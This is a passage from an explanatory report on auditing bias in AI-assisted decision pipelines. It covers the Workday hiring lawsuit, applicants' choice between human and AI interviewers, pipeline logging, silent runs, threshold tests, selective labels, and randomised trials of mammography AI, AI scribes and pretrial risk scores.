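1. People who want to join list every employer to which they have applied through Workday since September 2020.
2. Workday gives an independent administrator a list of the employers that used its AI features in that period. The administrator checks each person's applications against it. Someone who applied only to other employers cannot join.
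3. The two sides ask Workday's customers whether the AI features recommended each person who joined. The plaintiffs eventually have to show that the features did not recommend them.

The stages separate the employer's choice from the tool's output. The first check shows only that an employer used a feature at some time, not that the employer used it for the vacancy in question or that the tool scored a particular applicant.

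More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit against Workday. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group, arguing that for the overwhelming majority of them there was no evidence that its AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It also opposed a separate request to certify nationwide classes, which it said could include millions of applicants. The court has not ruled on these arguments, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the court has allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

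In one argument, Workday compares employers that had switched on the challenged features with employers that had not. The plaintiffs' statements describe applications to 112 employers that had switched on at least one feature and nearly 500 that had switched on none. Workday says applicants reported the same results from both groups, either a rejection or no reply.

This comparison is less informative than it sounds. People join a lawsuit like this because employers turned them down, so their statements would describe rejections from both kinds of employer even if the AI had made rejection far more likely. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at employers with the features on and at employers with them off. That test seems impossible with the evidence gathered so far because, according to Bot Mutiny, the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants'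 ages.

Workday makes a stronger point about responsibility when it says that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject. If an employer switched on a feature and its recruiters ignored the result, the tool cannot have caused the rejections. But this also makes it hard for applicants to prove their case even if the tool did harm them, because the employers hold the records of what recruiters saw.

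### Recruiters who choose candidate by candidate

Few studies observe recruiters deciding candidate by candidate whom to put through a screen. In the Workday case, employers turn the screen on or off for whole companies or vacancies, and New York's audits begin after the tool has assessed someone. We therefore have no hiring data like the German mammography data, which recorded both the software's result and each radiologist's decision whether to use it.

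A recruiter might read the CVs of applicants from familiar universities and leave the rest to the software, or run a skills test only on people whose experience seems doubtful. Either habit could give two groups quite different chances, even if the tool treats them the same. This is plausible given what happens in policing and medicine, but no study described here measures it.

More detailed audits of the tool still miss applicants whom the recruiter never screened. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes changing the details in an application that reveal or hint at someone's sex, race or age, scoring it again and checking whether the decision changes. The method therefore needs a scored application to start from. In a test on census data, with high income standing in for getting through a screen, reviewing 5% of the decisions found 55% of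 the people harmed. This could help an employer decide which rejections to reconsider.

Experiments usually remove the recruiter's choice as well. *Better Together* (2025) compared finalists chosen using information from AI interviews with finalists chosen from CVs. Across two experiments, the share who passed the final interview was about 20 percentage points higher in the AI-interview group. This large gain suggests that an AI interview can reveal strengths that a CV doesn't show. If recruiters offered AI interviews mainly to applicants with promising CVs, applicants with thin CVs would miss the chance to show those strengths.

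### Letting applicants choose a human interviewer

Some employers let applicants choose whether to go through an AI screen. An employer may learn something from each applicant's choice, so offering everyone the same option may be less fair than it sounds.

Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes research by the economists Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi on 70,000 people who applied for real customer service jobs through a recruitment company, PSG Global Solutions. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Humans made the hiring decisions in all three groups. Jabarian and Reshidi then modeled what would happen under different rules, using data on the applicants' choices, the hiring decisions and how long new employees stayed.

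An applicant's choice of interviewer can indicate how strong they are. Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak applicants perform equally well in their interviews. Sixty of the strong ones and 40 of the weak ones chose a human, and the rest chose an AI. An employer that ignores this choice will think each applicant has a 50% chance of being strong. An employer that considers it will put the chance at 60% for people who chose a human and 40% for people who chose the AI. The second employer will pick better workers on average, but it will also turn away some of the 40 strong applicants who chose the AI.

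If applicants work this out, weak ones will start to choose a human too, and the choice will become less informative. Whether choice helps or harms an applicant therefore depends on what the employer does with it and what applicants know. The model gave these results:

| What happens to the choice | Employers | Stronger applicants | Weaker applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers ignore it | Lose | Gain as a group with weaker applicants | Gain as a group with stronger applicants |
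| Employers use it, and applicants don't know | Gain substantially | Gain | Lose |
| Employers use it, and applicants know | Gain slightly | Gain slightly | Lose |

When employers ignore which interviewer an applicant chose, applicants can pick the one, human or AI, that makes them look better. Employers then hire more people, including more who turn out to be poor matches. If employers take the choice into account, weaker applicants do worse than if employers had assigned interviewers at random. In simulations, combining human and AI screening produced the best overall results.

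Random assignment makes the data unusually strong, because applicants who had no choice provide a comparison for those who did. But the gains and losses in the table were calculated with the model rather than measured directly in the three groups, so they depend on the model's assumptions about what applicants know and want. All the jobs were in customer service, where talking well to a stranger is part of the work, so an AI voice interview might be less informative for other jobs.

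The research concerns stronger and weaker applicants, not groups such as women or older people, but the same mechanism could affect those groups. For example, older applicants might choose a human more often because they are less used to voice agents. If the employer has learned that people who choose a human tend to leave sooner, it would mark older applicants down without looking at anyone's age, and some of them would have been excellent employees.

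*Voice AI in Firms* (2025), an earlier paper by Jabarian and Luca Henkel, reports a field experiment with the same three options. AI interviews led to more job offers than human interviews, and more of the people hired were still in the job a month later. So an applicant who insists on a human may give up a better chance of an offer. But these results are averages, and an applicant who expects the AI to misunderstand them may still be right to avoid it.

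Employers in New York City must tell applicants how to request an alternative to the automated tool, if one is available, but the city's rules don't require employers to provide one. DLA Piper nevertheless describes this to employers as a right to opt out. An applicant who refuses the tool may have to apply elsewhere. As Wright and colleagues observe, no law requires an employer to publish the bias of its human reviewers, so an applicant who does get a choice cannot compare the reviewers' bias with the tool's.

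### Applicants who never finish

An applicant can also avoid a tool by abandoning the application. Announcing that AI will assess people may therefore change who applies before the tool scores anyone.

In field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs, Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci found that AI assessment narrowed the gap between men's and women's rates of completing their applications (*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, 2024). Their survey evidence suggested that women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators. Women may have particular reason to distrust human reviewers in a field dominated by men, so the result may not hold for nursing or teaching.

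A change like this can matter more than a small bias in the tool. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men start an application. If they expect a human to assess them, 500 women and 700 men finish it. If they expect AI, 650 of each finish. With a 10% pass rate for everyone, the company interviews 50 women and 70 men when applicants expect a human, and 65 of each when they expect AI. The impact ratio among people who finished is 1.00 in both cases.

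The effect could also go the other way. Applicants who expect AI to treat their group badly may leave when they read the notice that New York City requires. Under the city's definition, people who leave before submitting the required information are not candidates, so they are counted as neither selected nor rejected. An employer could detect this pattern by comparing how many people in each group started an application with how many finished it, if it asked about sex and race at the start of the form.

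## Measuring the whole pipeline from records

If an organisation keeps records of cases both with and without the AI tool, it can often find, without an experiment, the stage at which a gap between groups arises. Explaining the gap is harder, and some popular tests can indicate bias against the wrong group.

### What to log

A pipeline audit needs a record of every eligible case, made before anyone decides whether to use the tool. A hospital could make this record when a patient arrives, and an employer could make it when someone starts an application.

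| What to record | What auditors can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every eligible case, with its time and place | Call rates, and which cases went uncalled |
| The person's group, and who recorded it | Gaps between groups |
| Who called the tool, and why | Whether a few members of staff or a written rule explain a gap |
| The input, the tool's version and settings, and the output | Error rates, and how another version would have performed |
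| What staff did next, and whether they had seen the output | How often staff acted on flags in each group |
| The outcome, including for uncalled cases | Harm from wrong flags, and cases that everyone missed |

Organisations most often lack records of the people for whom staff didn't use the tool. These records need to include a reason too, since an AI scribe may be off because the patient refused or because the doctor didn't bother. Asking staff for the reason in a random sample of these cases would take less of their time than asking in every case.

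Auditors also need to know who decided which group each person belongs to. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) found that child welfare investigators misclassified the race of 8–9% of Black and white children, judged against the children's self-reports. These mistakes hid about 24% of the unexplained racial gap in foster care placements. South Wales Police records only the ethnicity that officers perceive, so its figures could have a similar problem. But an officer who discriminates acts on perceived ethnicity, so ideally a log would include both perceived and self-reported ethnicity.

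Different organisations often hold the records for different stages. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel report in *Racial bias as a multi-stage, multi-actor problem* that in American federal courts, for example, prosecutors' requests to detain someone and judges' intermediate decisions are often not public. Safety and Justice Challenge's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Disparities From Arrest to Sentencing* (2026) urges local justice systems to examine disparities at each decision point, but reports that significant data problems limited its analysis. A case number that stays with a person across organisations would remove one obstacle.

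### Silent runs

In a silent run, an organisation runs the tool on cases without showing anyone the result. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* why this is possible for software but not for people. An organisation that has the inputs can run an AI system on a case that staff decided last year, but it can't find out what a loan officer who saw the AI's advice would have decided without it.

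Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients in each of two groups, and doctors use a diagnostic tool on 60% of group A and 30% of group B. A silent run on the remaining patients flags 2% in group A (80 people) and 5% in group B (350 people). Doctors are therefore leaving out many more people in group B whom the tool would have flagged. If the silent run had flagged only 0.5% of the remaining patients in group B (35 people), the lower rate of use in that group would look much more sensible.

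The German breast screening study had something close to a silent run, because the software scored every woman's images. An employer can likewise score the CVs of referred applicants, but many tools would be harder to run this way. A sepsis model cannot use a blood test that no one ordered. To run face-matching software silently, police would have to photograph the people whom officers had left alone, which would impose the burden that the audit was meant to measure.

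A hospital would also need a plan for when a silent run finds a likely tumour. It could run the tool on stored images soon after doctors make their decisions, and ask a separate doctor to review anything urgent.

### Random checks of uncalled cases

A silent run shows what the tool would have flagged, but the tool may be wrong. To find out how many uncalled people had the condition, someone has to check a random sample of them by a reliable method.

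If a hospital checks 500 of 10,000 uncalled patients and finds that 5 are ill, it can estimate that about 100 of the 10,000 are ill. But because the sample includes so few ill patients, the 95% interval runs from about 30 to 230.

Combining the check with a silent run gives a more precise estimate. Suppose the tool silently flags 200 of the 10,000. Reviewers check all 200 and find 60 ill patients, then check 500 of the other 9,800 and find 2. Each person in that sample represents 19.6 people, so the estimate is 60 plus about 39, or about 99 ill patients. The interval narrows to roughly 65 to 200.

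Rereading old mammograms burdens only the reviewers, whereas random face scans or home inspections would burden innocent people. An existing record can sometimes replace the check. For example, a cancer registry will eventually list many of the cancers that screening missed.

### Splitting a gap by stage

With a complete log, an auditor can calculate how much of a gap arises at each stage. In this hypothetical example, the final action is a burden, such as an investigation.

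| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call rate | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Share flagged when called | 5% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Share acted on when flagged | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Actions per 10,000 eligible people | 24 | 10 | 2.4 |

The ratios multiply, so $2 \times 1 \times 1.2 = 2.4$. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which gives each stage a share of the gap. The share that arises at the call is

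$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 2.4} \approx 79\%$$

The remaining 21% arises when staff respond to flags, and the tool itself contributes nothing.

An auditor could instead divide up the difference of 14 actions per 10,000. If group A's call rate fell to 4% and nothing else changed, the group would have 12 actions instead of 24, so the difference in call rates would account for 12 of the 14. But if the auditor first lowered group A's response rate to 50%, its actions would fall to 20, and lowering the call rate would then remove 10. The call rate's share is therefore 86% or 71%, depending on which rate is lowered first. The logarithmic split gives the same shares in either order, although its percentages are harder to translate into numbers of people.

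### When the split shows what would happen

These percentages describe where the gap arises. They do not necessarily predict what would happen if the organisation made the call rates equal.

Suppose staff halve group A's call rate by dropping the cases that seem least suspicious. The tool had flagged 2% of those cases, compared with 8% of the cases that remain. Group A would then have 32 flags per 10,000 people instead of 40, and about 19 actions instead of 24. Actions would fall to 12, as the split suggests, only if the dropped cases were typical of all the calls.

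An auditor who reads the split causally has to assume that a change at one stage would not change the rates at later stages. This assumption might fail for other reasons too, for instance if staff with fewer flags investigate a larger share of them.

Calling the gap unfair requires a further assumption, that the two groups had the same need for a call.

The clearest real example is *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (2023), in which Baron, Doyle and colleagues studied over 200,000 reports of child maltreatment in Michigan. Hotline staff decide which reports to investigate, and an investigator then decides whether to place the child in foster care. The researchers compared Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home, which they measured mainly by whether a new investigation would follow within six months.

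Hotline staff sent reports about Black children for investigation 8% more often than reports about white children with the same potential for maltreatment. Investigators then placed Black children in foster care 50% more often. Over both stages, Black children were 55% more likely to enter foster care. Hotline staff accounted for 13% to 19% of that gap, depending on the order of the calculation, and investigators accounted for the rest.

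The researchers could draw causal conclusions because chance largely determined who handled each report. The hotline sends each call to the staff member who has waited longest, and most local offices assign investigators in rotation. The analysis leaves out the people who make the reports, so the 55% does not include any bias among teachers or police officers who contact the hotline.

The gap alone also does not show which group was harmed. Nearly all of the gap was among children who faced further maltreatment at home, of whom 8.5% of the Black children and 4.5% of the white children entered care. Earlier research in Michigan had found that such children do better in foster care, so the gap may have harmed the white children, a larger share of whom were left at home. An audit that counted every placement as a burden would have missed this possibility.

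A later stage can also undo a gap from an earlier one. Grossman and colleagues used ten years of records from a US federal district court to follow defendants between arrest and trial. The agency that advises judges recommended detention for Black defendants more often than for white defendants of similar risk, but the researchers found no corresponding gap in the judges' decisions. Hispanic defendants were less likely to be released at their first hearing than white defendants of similar risk, mainly because prosecutors asked to detain them more often. A defendant detained at that hearing may spend several days in jail before a judge reconsiders, so the researchers recommend reporting the gap at each stage as well as the total gap.

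### Choosing a benchmark population

Without a log of eligible cases, an auditor needs another comparison group. That group should resemble the people for whom using the tool would have been appropriate, and the staff being audited should not decide who is in it. The South Wales comparison with residents fails the first test because most residents never meet the conditions for a scan, and the comparison with people arrested fails the second because police officers decide whom to arrest.

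*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) summarises alternatives that researchers have used to study traffic stops. One team estimated who was on the road from drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes. Others used speed cameras, which photograph drivers regardless of race. Another method compares stops in daylight with stops after dark, when officers can't easily see who is driving.

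Auditors can also compare each officer with colleagues who patrol the same area at the same time. This works well for finding an officer who behaves unusually, but it will miss a bias that the whole team shares. For an AI tool, auditors could similarly compare doctors on the same ward and shift.

Matching a benchmark too closely to the cases in which people called the tool can hide bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out, for example, that when banks refused loans in minority neighbourhoods, a comparison of applicants from the same neighbourhood would have shown no racial gap.

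### Hit rates and the spread of risk

Hit-rate tests don't need a benchmark population. The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at how often decisions succeed. If police searches of Black drivers find drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

However, the hit rate is an average over everyone officers search, whereas bias concerns the lowest level of suspicion at which they will search someone. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell these types apart, and they search anyone with at least a 10% chance, regardless of race. Searches of white drivers therefore succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time. The test would find bias against Black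 drivers, although officers applied the same standard to everyone. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

Employers face the same difficulty, as *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) explains. The average performance of a company's hires depends on both the company's standard and how qualifications vary within each group.

Checking the search rate as well does not always help. In a second example, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" ones, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Officers could produce these figures by searching red drivers who have at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband and blue drivers who have at least a 25% chance. That is bias against blue drivers, even though the higher search rate and lower hit rate for red drivers suggest the opposite. This can happen if risk varies more among blue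 drivers, so that officers can more easily tell which of them are carrying contraband.

### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues responded with the threshold test, which estimates the level of suspicion at which officers search each group. It combines search rates and hit rates in a statistical model with three unknowns for each group in each police department: the average risk, the spread of risk and the search threshold.

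Two observed rates cannot determine three unknowns, so the test assumes that the average and spread of risk follow a common pattern across departments, with one adjustment for race and another for the department. It then fits the thresholds for all the departments together.

The researchers applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

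| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated search threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Hit rates alone suggest only slight bias against Black drivers, but the estimated threshold for searching them is less than half that for white drivers. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband 16% of the time and searches of white drivers 13% of the time, which suggests bias against white drivers. But the threshold test estimated search thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers.

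The reasons for searches in Raleigh support the threshold test there. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband. Such searches find contraband about half the time, so they could have raised the hit rate for Black drivers even if officers searched other Black drivers on weak suspicion.

However, Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, criticise the test for being sensitive to the exact form of its model and for producing estimates that the data alone cannot determine. Goel is an author of both papers.

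Gaebler and Goel's alternative again compares groups' search rates and hit rates, but draws a conclusion only when both point the same way. They prove that this conclusion is correct if the share of people who belong to a given group either keeps rising or keeps falling as risk rises. The red and blue drivers violate this condition because their risks have such different spreads. They found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and police stops, although they had to estimate risk from incomplete records.

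In 2.8 million California stops from 2022, the combined test found that 33 of 56 police agencies discriminated against Black people in searches, and 32 against Hispanic people. Hit rates alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies treated white people more harshly than Black people. The combined test's results seem more believable, but it doesn't measure how large the bias is.

Auditors could apply the test to calls to an AI tool. If the tool is burdensome, a higher call rate and a lower hit rate for one group suggest that staff call it too readily for that group. If the tool is helpful, a lower call rate and a higher hit rate suggest that staff require stronger signs of need before calling it for that group. Auditors have to define a hit by something more reliable than the tool's own flag, because otherwise a tool that often wrongly flags one group would make calls for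 that group look justified. The test could also fail if staff can judge risk much more easily in one group, for example because they share a language with its members.

### Selective labels

Hit rates cover only the cases on which somebody acted. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this problem its name and uses bail as its main example. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

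According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on such records estimates $P(Y \mid X, D=1)$ instead of $P(Y \mid X)$. Here $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is the recorded information and $D=1$ means that a person made the decision that revealed the outcome. The estimate therefore applies to a narrower set of cases than the model's developers may intend. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of this problem from medical testing, hiring, child welfare, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

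*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a proposed remedy that fills in missing outcomes where experts agree. If every expert would reject a certain kind of case, the developer assumes those cases would have turned out badly. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice, the developer will record their prejudiced judgments as real outcomes.

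### Comparing staff with similar caseloads

Disagreement among decision-makers can be more useful. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction, which uses the most lenient decision-maker's records to test a model. It might work like this for bail:

1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to return to court.
2. A stricter judge with a similar caseload releases 80 of 100, and 12 fail to return.
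3. The model ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and removes the 10 riskiest, leaving 80.
4. If 8 of those 10 had failed to return, only 10 failures remain, so the model does better than the stricter judge.

Every outcome in this comparison is known, but the method can test the model only at release rates below the lenient judge's. It provides no evidence about the ten people whom even that judge detained.

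Differences between staff can also help an auditor estimate how many people in each group needed a test. Suppose three doctors see similar patients and differ in how often they order the test.

| | Group A tested | Group A tests positive | Group B tested | Group B tests positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 50% | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Doctor 2 | 70% | 14% | 50% | 16% |
| Doctor 3 | 90% | 12% | 70% | 14% |
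| Estimate if everyone had a test | 100% | 11% | 100% | 11% |

The share of positive tests falls by one percentage point for every ten-point rise in testing. Extending this trend to 100% testing suggests that 11% of each group is ill. The groups therefore have the same need, but each doctor tests group B less. Doctor 2 finds 9.8 ill people per 100 in group A and 8 per 100 in group B, and so misses about 1 in 10 ill patients in group A and more than 1 in 4 in group B.

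The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- The doctors see similar patients. This could fail if some doctors mostly treat patients in beds while others work by video.
- A doctor affects the recorded result only by deciding whether to test. If doctors who test often are also better at taking samples, their results aren't comparable.
- The line continues in the same way beyond the highest testing rate.

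An auditor can avoid the last assumption by calculating the lowest and highest possible rates of illness. Doctor 3 tested 70% of group B and found 9.8 ill people per 100 members of the group. If none of the untested 30% were ill, the true rate would be 9.8%, and if all of them were, it would be 39.8%. For group A, the range is only 10.8% to 20.8%, because doctor 3 tested more of that group. A random check of untested patients would narrow either range.

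*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) used this kind of extrapolation in New York City, where court procedures assign bail judges almost at random. The researchers reasoned that a "supremely lenient" judge, who released nearly everyone, would reveal the average risk in each racial group. No such judge existed, so they estimated that risk by extrapolating from real judges. Judges released white defendants 5.3 percentage points more often than Black defendants with similar records. The researchers attributed 3.6 points of this gap to discrimination and the rest to differences in risk.

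Their method does not assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. Other methods that compare judges often make this assumption, which is doubtful when judges care about different things. For example, one doctor may test patients with chest pain and another may test those with breathlessness, so each would test some patients the other would not.

Baron and colleagues used the same approach in Michigan, where investigators placed only about 3.5% of investigated children in foster care. Few outcomes were therefore missing, and even the extreme assumptions left fairly narrow ranges. If staff use a tool in half of cases, the ranges could be too wide to be useful.

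### Fair stages that make an unfair whole

An auditor cannot avoid these difficulties by testing each stage separately, because stages that are each fair can combine into an unfair system. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that components that look unfair can also combine into a fair one.

Suppose two groups each include 100 people with a disease, and half of the ill people in each group have typical symptoms. A tool detects the disease in 90% of typical cases and 10% of atypical ones, so it would detect 50% of the cases in each group if doctors used it on every ill person. Doctors use it on only 50% of the ill people in each group.

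| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people with typical symptoms for whom doctors call the tool | 40 | 10 |
| Ill people with atypical symptoms for whom doctors call the tool | 10 | 40 |
| Cases found | 37 | 13 |

Both stages treat the groups equally on average, yet the pipeline finds almost three times as many cases in group A. In group B, doctors mostly call the tool for people it cannot help. Bower and colleagues' rule for multiplying the stages would give the right answer here, because it uses the second stage's success rate among people who passed the first. That rate is 74% for group A and 26% for group B, but a model audit on a representative set of patients would measure 50% for both.

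A stage can also change whom people compete against. Dwork and colleagues describe a company that puts similar employees on teams at equal rates and later promotes the best performer on each team. If it always pairs minority employees with a more qualified majority colleague, perhaps to give them a mentor, the minority employees will rarely win promotion. An auditor who checked team selection and promotion separately would find nothing wrong with either.

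Dwork and colleagues propose designing the first stage so that it remains fair under a range of later rules. In the example, similar employees would need similar chances of joining each kind of team, as well as of joining any team at all. The company could then change its promotion policy within that range without redesigning how it forms teams. For an AI tool, this would mean checking how many cases staff use it on in each group and what kinds of cases those are.

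### Evaluating tools already in use

Recent proposals try to state how much an organisation can learn from incomplete records without guessing the missing data. D'Amour describes a framework by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues that compares human decisions with what an AI system would have decided alone. In lending, the records don't show whether applicants whom loan officers rejected would have defaulted. If the AI would have accepted 60 of them, anywhere from 0 to 60 could have defaulted. The framework reports this range instead of assuming that these applicants resemble the borrowers whom officers approved.

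*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about comparing fairness and accuracy. When decision-makers know things that the records leave out, an analyst can estimate only a range of possible results. To get a single estimate, the analyst has to assume that the records contain everything relevant to who was selected, and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. The second assumption is false at a hospital where doctors never use the tool for patients with interpreters, however many records the hospital has.

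Correcting bias at a late stage can also require information about an earlier one. In their study of race records, Baron and colleagues examined algorithmic recommendations designed to remove the total racial gap in foster care placements. The right recommendations depended on how much discrimination had already occurred when hotline staff screened calls. An agency that adjusted its algorithm using only the cases that reached investigators could therefore fail to remove the total gap.

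## Measuring the whole pipeline by experiment

Records cannot show how a tool would perform on patients for whom doctors never use it, but an experiment can if it randomises a step that a doctor normally decides. The organisation has to choose that step carefully, because if staff no longer decide when to use the tool, the experiment cannot show what they would have decided.

### What to randomise

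An organisation can randomise four things:

| What to randomise | Question it answers | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the tool | What happens if we buy it and let staff use it as they like? | Worker or site |
| Display of its output | Does seeing the result change decisions and outcomes? | Case |
| A prompt to use it | What does extra use achieve in cases where staff can be persuaded? | Case or worker |
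| The cases on which it must run | What would the tool achieve if nobody chose? | Case |

Randomising by case gives the most precise results, but the same worker then handles cases with and without the tool. A judge who sees a risk score for every second defendant may start to apply what they learn from the scores to the others, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is.

Randomising by worker reduces this problem, but patients of the same doctor tend to resemble each other, so each extra patient adds less information. If each doctor has $m$ patients, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in outcomes lies between doctors, the effective sample size is the number of patients divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 100 doctors, 100 patients each and $\rho = 0.05$, the 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones.

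Randomising by site makes sense when a tool changes how a whole department works, but it usually leaves only a few sites to compare, so one unusual hospital can distort the result.

### Intention-to-treat analysis

Suppose a hospital gives a diagnostic tool to a randomly chosen half of its doctors, who use it mostly for their healthiest patients. Comparing the patients on whom the tool was used with the rest would bring back the selection effect that the trial was meant to remove. An intention-to-treat analysis instead compares all patients of the doctors who were given the tool with all patients of the other doctors, whether or not their doctor used it for them.

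An intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of offering the tool, which is usually what a manager needs to know. But the results for different groups are easy to misread. Suppose that in both groups, doctors find 2.0 extra cancers per 1,000 patients when they use the tool, but doctors with access use it for 50% of group A and only 10% of group B. The intention-to-treat effect is then 1.0 per 1,000 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The hospital might ask the developer to improve the software for group B, although it works equally well for both groups.

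### The encouragement design

In an encouragement design, researchers randomise a reminder to use the AI tool and let staff decide whether to use it. Suppose the reminder appears on the screen for a random half of mammograms. It raises use of the tool from 20% to 60%, and detections rise from 5.0 to 5.8 per 1,000 women.

The intention-to-treat effect of the prompt is 0.8 per 1,000. Dividing it by the increase in use gives the effect per added use:

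$$\frac{5.8-5.0}{0.60-0.20} = \frac{0.8}{0.4} = 2.0 \text{ per } 1{,}000$$

To see whom this result describes, we can sort the women by what their radiologist would do:

| What the radiologist would do | Share of women | Effect of the prompt on use |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool with or without a prompt | 20% | None |
| Use it only with a prompt | 40% | Tool used instead of not used |
| Not use it in either case | 40% | None |

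The whole difference of 0.8 must come from the middle row, because the prompt changed nothing for anyone else. The trial's result would be the same whether the tool finds 5 extra cancers per 1,000 among women for whom radiologists always use it, or none. If radiologists ignore the prompt for patients with interpreters, the trial provides no evidence about those patients.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

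- Chance alone decides who gets the prompt.
- The prompt affects detection only by changing whether radiologists use the tool. If the reminder also makes them look harder and this alone finds 0.2 extra cancers per 1,000, the tool's effect per added use is only $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$.
- Nobody uses the tool less because of the prompt. An annoying reminder could have that effect on some radiologists.
- A prompt for one woman does not affect how radiologists read another woman's images.

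The prompt also has to change behaviour substantially. If it raised use by only two percentage points, dividing by 0.02 would multiply any random error in the detection rates by 50.

### MASAI and the removal of choice

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored every mammogram, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 per 1,000 in the ordinary screening group.

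Radiologists could not choose which women got the AI, so they could not switch between viewers in the way that complicated Germany's PRAIM study. Since nearly everyone in the AI group got the AI, the intention-to-treat effect of 1.4 per 1,000 is close to the effect of using the system.

Ciurescu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 9% to 51% for the relative gain, and report that the AI group needed 44% less screen reading. They rate the certainty of this evidence as moderate. Their pooled estimate from three prospective trials is much less precise. Its interval runs from a 17% loss to a 55% gain, which is too wide to show whether the 22% gain in non-randomised studies is too high.

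MASAI tested the software together with a rule for assigning radiologists, and it does not show what would happen if radiologists could decline the AI. If they declined it for 40% of women, and the AI never makes detection worse, the gain in detection could be anywhere from zero to the full 1.4 per 1,000, depending on which women they left out.

### Two AI scribes and 238 physicians

Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomised access to AI scribes. As Wolfe and Welsh describe the trial, 79 physicians got a scribe called DAX, 79 got one called Nabla, and 80 got neither. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group, but did not change significantly with DAX. Neither tool significantly changed the time physicians spent on records after hours.

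Physicians used their assigned scribe in only about 30% of visits. If all of Nabla's benefit came from those visits, the saving per scribed visit was roughly $9.5/0.3 \approx 32\%$. This estimate could be too high if having a scribe also led physicians to write shorter notes in their other visits. It also covers only visits in which physicians chose to use the scribe, so using Nabla in every visit might save less per visit.

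The DAX result is a reason to doubt some of the observational evidence. Stanford's emergency doctors also used DAX, and before any adjustment they spent 28% less time on notes in visits where they used it. In the trial, the same saving in 30% of visits would have cut average note time by about 8%, close to the reduction with Nabla. Emergency departments differ from ordinary clinics, but Stanford's doctors may also have used DAX for visits that were quicker to write up anyway.

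An organisation that doesn't want to deny anyone a scribe can randomise when each clinician gets one. Wolfe and Welsh describe a 24-week trial of this kind, called a stepped-wedge trial, with 66 practitioners. The scribe reduced documentation time by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day.

In both trials, the unit was the clinician. To study fairness, researchers would also need to count which patients' visits clinicians chose to record.

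### Showing a risk score to judges

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether judges saw a risk score when deciding how to release people after an arrest. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses criminal history and age to estimate the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It comes with a recommendation to require cash bail or to accept a signed promise to return.

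In the experiment reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even, so the tool ran silently on the control group.

Accuracy was harder to measure because of the selective labels problem, which here affects everyone a judge required to pay cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that randomisation still lets researchers compare decisions with and without the score.

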